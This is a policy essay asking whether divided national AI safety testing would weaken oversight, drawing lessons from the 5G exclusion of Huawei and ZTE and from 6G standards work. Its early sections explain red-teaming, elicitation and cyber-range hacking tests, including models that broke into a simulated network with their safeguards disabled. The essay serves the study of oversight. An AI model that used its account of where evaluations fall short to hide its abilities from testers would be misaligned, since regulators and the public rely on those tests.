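# Would a geopolitical split in AI safety testing weaken global oversight? The lesson of 5G and 6G standards

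## Technical standards, safety testing and the ways each can split

Developers release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in many countries at once, but governments test those models separately. The United States, the European Union and China each have their own testing regime, meaning the laws, agencies, methods and agreements a government uses to have AI models tested. Rivalry among the same powers has already partly divided mobile telephony. Western governments shut the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G networks, and companies and governments now argue over whether 6G will keep a single worldwide standard. If AI testing divides too, governments may know less about which models are dangerous. How serious that would be depends on what divides.

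Suppose a company releases one model worldwide. American testers spend two weeks trying to get it to break into a simulated company network, but the model fails. European officials read the company's own account of the risks and find it complete. A Chinese laboratory puts a fixed list of questions to the model and finds that the answers meet a national standard. Each office has learned something about the model, but it would be hard to say that any of them knows whether it is safe. Nobody asked whether the model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The Americans cannot tell where the Chinese pass mark would fall on their own scale, and the Europeans have relied on the company's own tests.

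### Standards, laws and proof of conformity

A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together or lets a tester judge them against the same requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, formally defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules or characteristics for repeated use. The requirements may concern performance or design. A performance standard for water pipes specifies the pressure a pipe must withstand and how to test it, but lets the maker choose the material. A design standard might require copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel even if it would withstand the same pressure.

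A standard is not legally binding on its own. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) follows the World Trade Organization in using "standard" for voluntary specifications and "technical regulation" for mandatory ones. A toaster that doesn't meet a standard may sell badly, but one that doesn't meet a technical regulation can't legally be sold. In practice the two often overlap, because a legislature can make a standard mandatory by referring to it in law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a softer link in the EU, where a system that meets the European standards written for the AI Act will be presumed to comply with the Act. A developer could still prove compliance another way, but would have more to prove. The paper also reports that China attaches compulsory domestic standards to its AI rules.

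Someone must then show that the product meets the standard, which engineers call conformity assessment. In the simplest form, the maker assesses the product alone and issues a supplier's declaration. Carnahan and Phelps consider this suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where the authorities can take bad products off the market. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, fails the last condition because no authority can recall the copies.

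When a buyer or regulator wants more confidence, an independent laboratory runs the tests. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires this for children's products. The laboratory reports data but does not judge the product. In certification, an independent body reviews the evidence and states that the product meets the requirements. Radio transmitters in the United States need such a certificate from a private body approved by the telecoms regulator. These bodies then take samples from the market to check whether later units still conform. Accreditation bodies check that the laboratories and certifiers are competent.

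In these terms, a developer that publishes its own safety results is making something close to a supplier's declaration, and a government institute that tests the model is doing independent testing, but neither amounts to certification.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks and produces a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for weaknesses, adapting their attacks to the model. This lets them find worst cases that fixed tasks would miss, but the results are harder to repeat because they can vary with the team's members, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model has.

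To test a model's hacking ability, for example, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network of computers with weaknesses in it, and leave the model to attack it from initial access to the end. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute described its hardest range to date, which has no deliberately planted way in and has stronger security controls than its earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in every completed run without human help, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke through.

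The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its result shows what the models can do but not how much of that a member of the public could get them to do. Drawing out a model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation, also requires good prompts, suitable tools, and enough time and computing power. A model that fails under poor elicitation may succeed for a more patient attacker, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low.

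Getting from a test result to a judgement of safety takes reasoning. One way to set out that reasoning is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. A developer might claim that its model cannot take over a well-defended company network by itself. The evidence would be a series of failed attempts on a cyber range. For those failures to count, the argument would have to show that the range was no harder than a real network, that the elicitation was strong, and that the testers made enough attempts.

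The institute's results would make such a claim very hard to defend for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its developer would need a different claim, for instance that the safeguards keep users from reaching the ability, and a test with the safeguards switched off is no evidence for that. The same model can therefore need several tests that answer separate questions. Good evidence and a good argument together produce safety assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments already base release decisions partly on evaluations.

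### Specifications, suppliers and assurance

When countries fall out over a technology, the result can be a split in specifications, where two blocs use technical standards that do not work together. For example, if one country's sockets take round pins and another's take flat ones, a kettle bought in the first country will not fit the sockets in the second.

Suppose sockets are the same everywhere, but one government forbids its citizens to buy kettles from a particular foreign maker. The banned kettle would still boil water in any kitchen. This is a split in suppliers, because the two blocs follow the same specification but buy from different companies.

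When assurance splits, two countries may use the same sockets and buy kettles from the same manufacturers, but each refuses to accept the other's safety tests. A manufacturer must get the same kettle tested in two laboratories, and neither regulator can legally use the information in the other country's certificate.

One of these splits can occur without the others. Faveri and colleagues give the example of the shipping container. Its standard dimensions let it move between ships, trains and lorries worldwide, even though countries disagree about speed limits, drivers' rest and what a container may hold. In telecoms, the exclusion of Huawei and ZTE divided suppliers, while the argument over 6G is about specifications. 3GPP, an industry partnership, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, have so far kept specifications common. The dispute over AI testing is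 mainly about assurance.

The usual remedy for divided assurance is mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction agrees to accept test results or certificates issued in another. Certification organisations around the world have for years accepted each other's safety reports on electrical goods through a scheme run by the International Electrotechnical Commission. World trade rules encourage governments to do the same. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, this applies only if the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to its own, so a government that distrusts the foreign tester can decline.

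There is little mutual recognition in AI for a split to disrupt. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group at Chinese institutions, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certification, an indicator that also covered dispute resolution and enforcement across borders. The figure is rough, because the assessment relied on public information and was not intended to rank countries. Still, it suggests that a split in AI assurance would mostly prevent links from forming and would break few existing ones.

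### Coverage and comparability

Two properties of testing help describe what a split would damage. The first is coverage, the share of relevant models, risks and stages of release that a competent tester examines with enough access. Carnahan and Phelps give an example of poor coverage in which an electrical safety standard for coffee pots covers the cord but not the heating element. Every pot might pass, and buyers would still not know whether the pots were safe. Similarly, testing an AI model for hacking but not for help with biological weapons would not show whether the model was safe.

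The definition requires only a competent tester, whichever government pays. Two regimes that reject each other's certificates could in principle still test every model between them.

Comparability is the degree to which results from different regimes can be placed on a common scale with known error. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers are comparable because a formula converts one reading into the other and the makers state how far off each instrument may be. AI evaluations have no such formula. The World Internet Conference's writing group observes that evaluators may reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different risk classifications, benchmarks and red-team tasks. It wants evaluators to state their scope and limits, and to distinguish a model's underlying dangerous abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

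Suppose, for example, that a second government had run the hacking test on GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on and recorded no successful break-ins. Anyone who saw only the two headline figures would think the testers disagreed, although both results could be correct.

Some governments have begun to agree on what a test report must contain for others to understand it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom, but not China. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluators should state their objective beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, record what elicitation they used, and give estimates of uncertainty. They have not settled how to test a whole AI system,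 with its tools and filters, rather than just the model. They also have not settled how much to publish when test details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

Tests can have wide coverage but poor comparability. If three governments each tested every important model for every serious risk on their own private scales, no important model would go untested. But no government could use another's results to rank models, or to tell whether a model that passed abroad would have failed at home.

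The reverse also happened in July 2026, when the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the most recent leading models, both at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and at attacking a simulated corporate network. Both governments could read the same results and compare them with those of other models. But the evaluation tested only hacking, so it added no coverage of other risks.

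### Working together and being safe

Some standards are meant to make products work together, while others are meant to prevent harm. Carnahan and Phelps touch on this difference when they mention a plug that does not fit the outlet and one that appears to fit but raises the danger of fire or electric shock. The owner of the first plug discovers the problem immediately, without testing. The second plug works normally until it fails, so its owner depends on someone having tested it beforehand.

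A compatibility standard is used to determine whether two devices can connect, which is fairly easy to establish. Makers have a commercial reason to follow it, since a phone that cannot join the network is worth little. A safety standard is used to judge whether a risk is acceptable, which requires both measuring the risk and deciding how much is too much. People who agree on the measurement can still disagree about the decision.

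A mobile phone must follow 3GPP's technical specifications to connect to a network, and it must also stay within legal safety limits on the radio energy that a user's body absorbs. The US limit for the head is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue, while the EU limit is 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over ten grams. The same phone therefore faces two safety limits even though it follows one worldwide technical standard. Because the averaging differs, testers cannot convert a reading under one limit into a reading under the other by simple arithmetic.

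AI safety evaluations belong in the same category as the radio limits for phones. A model that failed an evaluation, or was never tested, runs as smoothly as one that passed, so users get no obvious sign of the problem, as they would with a plug that doesn't fit. The limits are also much less settled for AI than for phones. Bengio and colleagues expect that acceptable thresholds may differ between regions, and they find no established way to check, before a model's release, its developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

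## How Huawei and ZTE were shut out of Western 5G networks

Huawei and ZTE, two companies from Shenzhen in southern China, make the base stations, switches and software that mobile operators use to run their networks. Western governments acted separately to keep them out of 5G, mostly between 2018 and 2022, without a treaty or joint decision. Each used the legal powers available to it, such as an export ban in one country and a condition in a radio licence in another. The EU began with voluntary advice and was still negotiating binding limits in December 2026.

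### The American measures

In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives published its year-long investigation into Huawei and ZTE. The committee advised federal agencies to keep the companies' equipment out of their systems and urged private operators to buy from other suppliers. The advice had no legal force, and small rural operators kept buying the equipment because it was cheap.

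ZTE was the first to be hit hard, in a case unrelated to 5G. It had pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. After President Trump intervened, the department lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million in escrow and a new board.

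Congress then barred federal agencies from buying Huawei or ZTE equipment, through a section of the annual defence act signed in August 2018. From August 2020, the section also barred them from signing contracts with companies that used that equipment.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. By the end of the year the listing covered Huawei and 114 foreign affiliates. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) explained that the restrictions applied to companies and individuals anywhere in the world if the goods, software or technology fell under American export law.

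That proviso left a gap, because Huawei designed many of its own chips and had the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them, and those chips contained too little American content to be covered by the listing. In May 2020 the department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. In August it extended them again to cover such chips regardless of who designed them. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so from September 2020 Huawei had to rely largely on chips it had already stockpiled.

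In March 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, published its Covered List of equipment that it considered an unacceptable risk to national security, including equipment from Huawei and ZTE. At first this meant only that operators could not spend federal subsidies on the equipment. In November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new equipment from the two companies, which closed the American market to it. Authorisation had previously depended on a product's technical merits, but the FCC now looked first at who had made it.

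### Britain and Sweden

Britain reversed its policy on Huawei within six months. In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the equipment at the edge of a 5G network, the part that connects to phones, but to keep it out of the core, the central system that authenticates users and routes their traffic. New American trade rules on chips in May 2020 then led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to change its security assessment, although nobody had found a new flaw in Huawei's equipment. The centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for the security of Huawei's products, because the company would have to rebuild them around unfamiliar parts. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Parliament provided the legal powers in the Telecommunications (Security)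 Act 2021, and ministers issued binding orders in October 2022.

In October 2020, shortly before an auction of 5G frequencies, the Swedish regulator announced that winning bidders could not install Huawei or ZTE equipment to use those frequencies and would have to remove existing equipment by January 2025. It acted on the advice of the armed forces and the security service. Huawei challenged the decision in the Swedish courts and lost in 2021, then lost again on appeal in 2022.

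### The EU moves from advice towards law

The EU could not order its members to follow, because national security is each state's own responsibility. In October 2019 the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency warned in a risk assessment about 5G suppliers from hostile countries or countries without democratic checks. The assessment did not name China, as ChinaFile's *The Future of Huawei in Europe* (2019) pointed out.

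The 5G toolbox followed three months later, with voluntary recommendations that included restrictions on high-risk suppliers. Governments applied it unevenly. *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that several governments barred Chinese equipment from their 5G cores. In 2023 the Commission openly named Huawei and ZTE and urged the hesitant states to act. Germany waited until July 2024 to agree with its operators that Chinese components would be removed from the core by the end of 2026.

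On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to make removal compulsory through a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act known as CSA2. The law firm CMS describes the process in *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*. The Commission would first designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, considering, for example, whether local law makes companies report software flaws to the state early and whether the state tolerates or supports hackers. Suppliers linked to a designated country would generally count as high-risk unless they provided clear evidence that its government had no undue influence over them. Mobile operators would then have at most 36 months from publication of the supplier list to remove those suppliers' components from the key parts of their networks.

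In late November 2026, the member states reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries such as China. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), citing Politico, attributes the retreat to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and would keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment, so Huawei is still exposed, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also notes. Governments have also asked for a looser deadline for removing risky suppliers. Under a proposal seen by Reuters, the timing would depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

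None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a summary of the proposal, confirms that Parliament has an equal say with the national governments. Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis has already objected that the EU will lose influence if it refuses to name its adversaries.

### The security case and the Chinese reply

Western officials argued mostly about what Beijing could make Huawei do, and rarely claimed to have caught the company spying through a 5G network. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and officials doubted that a Chinese company could refuse such an order or fight it in an independent court. Australia relied on this reasoning in August 2018, when it ruled out 5G suppliers likely to face extrajudicial orders from a foreign government. The European Commission's 2026 proposal reflects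 a similar concern. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), the drafters worry that a state could use its hold over a supplier to disrupt a service or plant hidden vulnerabilities in a product.

Software updates made it harder for inspections to dispel the worry. Manufacturers send new code to base stations for years after selling them, so an inspector who finds one version clean learns little about later ones. Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that former officials had traced a 2012 breach of an Australian telecoms network to malicious code in a Huawei update. Huawei rejected the account, and the Australian government did not publish evidence for it.

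The last argument against Huawei and ZTE was that countries could become dependent on them. Only a handful of companies can supply a complete 5G network. If most of a country's base stations come from one of them, that supplier's government can threaten to withhold parts and updates, even if it never uses the equipment for spying. After 2020, US restrictions added another risk, because a supplier cut off from advanced chips might be unable to maintain the equipment it had already sold.

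Huawei replied that it had never received an order to spy and would refuse one, and Beijing replied that security was a pretext. In April 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce told the European Commission that "non-technical risk" was subjective and arbitrary, that the proposal could breach several World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, and that China would take countermeasures if the EU went ahead. In June China took the complaint to a WTO meeting, where it called the measures highly discriminatory, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese industry alliance, told the state-run China News Service in *5G Did Not Stop China* (2026) that the United States led mobile technology until 5G and began to contain Chinese companies when it lost that lead.

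American conduct gave some support to the charge that security was a pretext. Trump rescued ZTE during trade talks with China, and in May 2019 he said that Huawei might become part of a trade deal. Governments don't normally bargain over grave dangers to national security. But the pretext theory doesn't explain other countries' decisions well. Britain had no large equipment maker to protect, and excluding Huawei was the more expensive choice. Sweden did have one, Ericsson, but its chief executive lobbied against the Swedish ban because the company stood to lose sales in China.

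The complaint about subjective criteria is better supported, and some European lawyers share it. Lawyers at CMS argue that the draft judges the safety of countries instead of the safety of components, and that companies cannot easily predict how this standard will be applied. In March 2026 Advocate-General Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave an opinion in a case that an Estonian operator had brought over limits on its Huawei equipment. CMS reports that she found that general suspicion of a country or its suppliers is not enough, and that authorities must examine what the particular hardware and software does and where in the network it sits. She also thought that operators might be entitled to compensation if the burden on them was disproportionate.

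### How a trade sanction reached standards meetings

The Entity List had an unintended effect on 3GPP, where engineers from competing companies write specifications together. One company proposes a method, the others question it, and they revise it until they agree. Huawei's engineers were among the most active participants. Under American export law, explaining to a foreign company how a technology works can count as an export, so an American engineer who described an unpublished design in a meeting with Huawei staff might have been breaking the law.

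Faegre Drinker's lawyers read the 2019 listing as prohibiting this kind of sharing. Others were unsure, and the uncertainty alone changed how people behaved. In May 2019 the IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then lifted the ban within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The department published guidance on standards work that August, but companies remained nervous. Reuters reported in May 2020 that engineers at some American technology companies had stopped engaging with Huawei on standards, and that Huawei had gained a stronger voice while they stayed silent.

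*U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a rule that technology and telecoms firms had sought. From 18 June 2020, American participants in standards organisations could release certain technology to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates without a licence, if they did so to help develop or revise a standard. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020), the exemption covered only the least sensitive technology, which either appears on no specific control list or is controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons, and commercial dealings stayed forbidden.

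In a statement quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department authorizes the release of certain technologies*, the department said it wanted American companies to contribute to standards "despite Huawei's pervasive participation". The rule's official abstract, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), also notes that Huawei had stayed active in international standards bodies after its listing. Washington could stop American firms from selling to Huawei but could not remove it from international meetings, where Chinese proposals would face less competition if American engineers stayed away or kept quiet.

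The 2020 exemption covered only Huawei, so American engineers faced the same doubts in standards meetings that included other companies on the Entity List. In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to every organisation on the list, and to software as well as technology. It loosened the terms again in July 2024 so that fear of breaking export rules would not keep American companies out of legitimate standards work.

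### What removal costs

American operators had bought relatively little Chinese equipment, most of it for small rural networks, but Congress still underestimated the cost of removing it. In December 2020 it set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse operators, but the FCC found in 2022 that eligible costs came to $4.98 billion. With a shortfall of $3.08 billion, the FCC could pay only about 40% of that. Some operators delayed the work or warned that they might have to switch off parts of their networks. In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the rest and repay it from a spectrum auction. China News Service noted that the auction did not take place until June 2026 and that the removal was still unfinished.

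Europe has far more equipment to remove. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, estimates in *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* that replacement would cost €30–40 billion. Seventeen heads of European operators cited the €40 billion figure in September 2026, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). According to CybersecAsia, the European Commission estimates the cost at €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years, which totals roughly €10–13 billion.

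Much of that gap arises because the Commission's figure covers only mobile networks, while GSMA Intelligence also counted fixed lines and the long-distance links between networks. For mobile networks alone, GSMA Intelligence puts the cost at €16–22 billion, or about €30–42 per mobile connection, according to ICT Business' *HRV rip out could cost EU up to EUR40 billion*. That is still well above the Commission's estimate, but far less than four times as much. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Seven operators commissioned the GSMA study, according to Paperjam's *Turning away from Huawei FTHome or ZTE*. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long argued for removal, complains in *Fact-Check* that the study recycles old arguments and carries important caveats about its own robustness.

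TelecomLead's *EU Rules Targeting Huawei and ZTE Could Cost Europe Over $430 bn* reports a third, much larger estimate of €367.8 billion between 2026 and 2030, which the consultancy KPMG produced for the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU. KPMG's study covered critical sectors well beyond telecoms, so its total is a poor guide to the cost of removing base stations.

Who pays for removing the equipment is also unsettled. In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, holding that the removal had gone beyond regulation and entitled the company to damages (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). If other courts agree, governments will have to pay some of the cost of their own security decisions.

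### Market shares before and after

Chinese equipment remains in Europe's networks despite the bans. Huawei has a 25% share of the EU's mobile networks and ZTE has 7%, according to GSMA Intelligence figures reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). China News Service cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers provide between a third and 40% of 5G equipment across Europe. Yet Strand Consult's *European Commission's Proposal Wants to Secure Telecom and 17 Other Critical Industries* counts about 60 of the EU's roughly 100 mobile networks as already free of high-risk suppliers. These figures are compatible if the remaining Chinese equipment is concentrated in a minority of networks, some of them large. That would also explain why EU operators disagree so sharply about the cost of replacing it.

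Huawei kept its share of the worldwide telecoms equipment market, which the market research firm Dell'Oro estimated at a little under 30% in 2019 and a little over 30% in 2024. Nokia and Ericsson, the two main Western suppliers, each stayed near 15%. Huawei's growth in China offset its losses elsewhere. Outside China, its share of mobile network equipment fell by two percentage points in 2020 alone, to about 20%, while Ericsson's rose to 35% and Nokia's to 25%. Meanwhile, China was building more 5G base stations than the rest of the world combined, and it bought nearly all of them from Chinese companies.

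Dell'Oro estimates that Ericsson and Nokia's combined share of Chinese mobile networks fell from 12% in 2020 to about 4% in 2024. In 2020 Ericsson won about 11% of a large 5G contract from China Mobile, the country's biggest operator. In the next round, in July 2021, nine months after the Swedish ban, it won about 2%. Ericsson's sales in mainland China fell by 2.5 billion Swedish kronor, then about $290 million, in a single quarter. Nokia's annual sales in Greater China dropped from about €2.2 billion in 2018 to less than €1.5 billion in 2023. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers were sending the European companies' bids for security reviews that could last months and used unexplained criteria, much as Chinese suppliers had complained of their treatment in Europe.

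The result is a partial split in suppliers. An operator that removes a Huawei base station replaces it with one from Ericsson or Nokia built to the same 3GPP specifications, so its customers' phones keep working, including on trips to China. A GSMA official told the South China Morning Post that Chinese participation in telecoms standards had continued to grow through the years of sanctions and that a geographic split of 5G standards was unlikely (*5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers*, 2021).

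The EU's draft could extend the division to security certification. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* reports that the Commission wants to bar certification bodies from certifying products from high-risk suppliers. Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation* adds that the draft would in effect keep suppliers from designated countries out of cybersecurity standardisation work. If the certification ban survives the negotiations, a Huawei product could meet every technical requirement and still be unable to get a European certificate.

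## Whether 6G will have one standard or two

The companies that wrote the 5G specifications together in 3GPP are now working there on 6G, and they expect the first networks around 2030. If the American and Chinese sides stopped working together before then, they would have separate specifications as well as partly separate suppliers, and a phone bought in Shanghai might not connect in Chicago.

### How companies write a mobile standard

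Almost everything in a mobile standard starts as a company's proposal to one of 3GPP's working groups. Each group handles part of the system, such as the radio signal or the messages between phone and network. In February 2026, for instance, Ericsson, the American operator AT&T and the Indian operator Jio Platforms proposed text on using AI in 6G radio networks, according to a list of meeting documents from 3GPP (2026). A group adopts a proposal once nobody sustains an objection. Delegates can also vote, with 71% of the votes cast needed to pass a proposal, but they rarely do.

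Every three months, senior delegates meet in plenary to approve the groups' work and settle questions on which a group could not agree, as the wireless research company Ofinno explains. TeleSemana's *La 6G entra en la hora de las decisiones* (2026) points out that research capacity matters greatly in this system because the process depends on technical contributions from companies. An operator may know what it wants to spend on a network but lack the engineers to write the proposals. Huawei has those engineers, so a sales ban did little to reduce its part in standards work.

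3GPP publishes its specifications in numbered releases, which *What SA#112 decided* (What the Spec) describes as snapshots. Engineers can add features to a release while it is open, but once it is frozen they only correct errors, because manufacturers have already built equipment to it.

The specifications have no legal standing of their own. Seven regional standards bodies, including ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States and CCSA in China, turn them into official standards. The radio specifications also go to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which compares them with the performance requirements for IMT-2030, its name for 6G. 3GPP sent its 5G core network specifications straight to the regional bodies and will probably do the same for 6G, according to *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026), a post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog.

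ITU approval does not guarantee a single worldwide standard. Any technology that meets the requirements can qualify, and for 3G the ITU approved five different radio technologies.

### The timetable

3GPP has split the early 6G work between two releases. Release 20 contains finished specifications for 5G-Advanced, an upgrade of 5G, but only studies for 6G, as the chair of the group responsible for the overall system said in a webinar (Jain, 2026, *3GPP Release 20*). Release 21 will contain the first 6G specifications. 3GPP's plenary in Singapore set the dates for Release 21 in June 2026, and the table shows them alongside the ITU's.

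| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | The ITU starts accepting 6G radio technologies |
| March 2027 | 3GPP freezes the service requirements and approves the scope of the 6G radio work |
| June 2028 | 3GPP freezes the system architecture |
| September 2028 | 3GPP freezes the physical layer, which covers the radio signal itself |
| December 2028 | 3GPP freezes the protocols, the rules for exchanging messages |
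| February 2029 | The ITU stops accepting submissions |
| March 2029 | 3GPP freezes the exact format of every message |

The 3GPP dates come from Qualcomm (2026), IEEE ComSoc and FirstNet, the American public-safety network authority. The ITU dates come from a second IEEE ComSoc post, *How NTIA "Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security" might influence 6G standards*.

Some accounts say the specification will be finished at the end of 2028 and others say March 2029, mostly because they differ on what counts as finished. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* explains that all the functions should be in place by the end of 2028, and engineers will then spend another quarter checking and correcting the message formats that devices use to communicate. A chip maker can't complete its software until those formats stop changing, so March 2029 is the better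 date for the final freeze. Before the Singapore meeting, 3GPP had said only that this freeze would come no earlier than March 2029.

The ITU will therefore stop accepting submissions a month before 3GPP finishes. This should cause little trouble, because the ITU assesses how well the radio performs, and 3GPP will have frozen the physical layer five months earlier.

### What earlier splits cost

Mobile phone standards have split before. In 1987 European countries agreed on a common digital system, GSM. The American regulator let each operator choose its own. Some chose GSM, while others, including Verizon and Sprint, chose CDMA, which the Californian company Qualcomm had developed. GSM gave each call its own time slot on a radio channel, while CDMA let many calls use the channel at once and told them apart by a code. The two were incompatible, so a customer who left Verizon for a GSM operator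 usually had to buy a new phone, and an ordinary Verizon phone did not work in most of Europe.

The split lasted into 3G, when 3GPP and a separate partnership, 3GPP2, wrote rival specifications. It ended for commercial reasons. By 2008 about four-fifths of the world's mobile connections used GSM or its successors, so their equipment was cheaper and came from more suppliers. Verizon chose 3GPP's 4G technology in 2007, and Qualcomm abandoned its own successor to CDMA a year later. Verizon still had to run its old CDMA network until the end of 2022. The rivalry also had a benefit, because the GSM camp adopted code division for its own 3G system after Qualcomm showed that it worked.

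China's national 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, was a more deliberate departure. State-owned Datang developed it with Siemens, partly to reduce China's royalty payments to foreign patent holders. The ITU approved it in 2000, but the Chinese government did not license 3G networks until January 2009, when it assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's biggest operator, and the foreign standards to its two smaller rivals. Few foreign manufacturers made phones for a technology that only one operator used, and China Mobile could not offer the iPhone until January 2014, more than four years after China Unicom. The Chinese magazine Caixin estimated in 2014 that China Mobile had spent over 188 billion yuan, about $30 billion, on the network. But Chinese companies gained engineering experience and a stronger position in the 4G negotiations, where 3GPP included a successor to TD-SCDMA as one mode of the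 common standard.

The dispute over WAPI, a Chinese security method for Wi-Fi, was about trust. In 2003 Beijing announced that every Wi-Fi device sold in China would have to use it. Foreign makers could get the necessary encryption only by working with designated Chinese companies, and Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China. Beijing suspended the rule in April 2004 after American trade pressure, and the International Organization for Standardization rejected WAPI two years later. Chinese regulators later approved Wi-Fi phones only if they supported WAPI as well as the ordinary method, so manufacturers had to add a feature but didn't have to design a separate phone.

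3GPP handled a similar demand with less trouble. In 2011 it added ZUC, a Chinese encryption algorithm, to the 4G specifications as a third option alongside two existing ones, so China could require its own algorithm without leaving the common standard.

The best-known 5G dispute ended in much the same way. In 2016 companies disagreed over channel coding, which adds extra bits to a transmission so that the receiver can repair errors. Qualcomm, Samsung and others favoured LDPC codes, which the American engineer Robert Gallager had invented around 1960. Huawei and most Chinese companies favoured polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan had invented much more recently in Turkey. At two meetings that autumn, delegates chose LDPC for the user's data and polar codes for the short control messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit. Every 5G phone therefore needs decoders for both, which makes the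 chip slightly more expensive. The political dispute continued into 2018, when Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of betraying Huawei by backing LDPC at one of the meetings, and Lenovo's founder had to defend the company in public.

### Why some people expect 6G to split

The governments that excluded Huawei from 5G have started to organise for 6G years before the equipment goes on sale. On 19 December 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Winning the 6G Race*, making it American policy to lead the world in 6G. In it, he told the State Department to build foreign support for the American position on new mobile frequencies at the ITU's next radio conference, which opens in Shanghai in October 2027.

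In March 2026 the Global Coalition on Telecoms (GCOT) published security principles for 6G. Its members are the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Sweden and Finland. GCOT (2026) wants each part of a network to prove its identity before it can reach other parts or their data, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. The Record's *Western allies form 6G security coalition amid tech rivalry with China* describes the principles as voluntary and non-binding.

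In July, a larger group of governments endorsed the *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (NTIA, 2026), organised by the American telecoms agency NTIA. The group included the United States and 24 others, among them Germany, France, Japan and South Korea. They want "like-minded nations" to shape 6G and warn that high-risk infrastructure in one country can endanger others. They agreed to name contact points within a month and to meet in 2027 to review progress. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said that American and allied leadership required "a dramatically different playbook" (NTIA, 2026).

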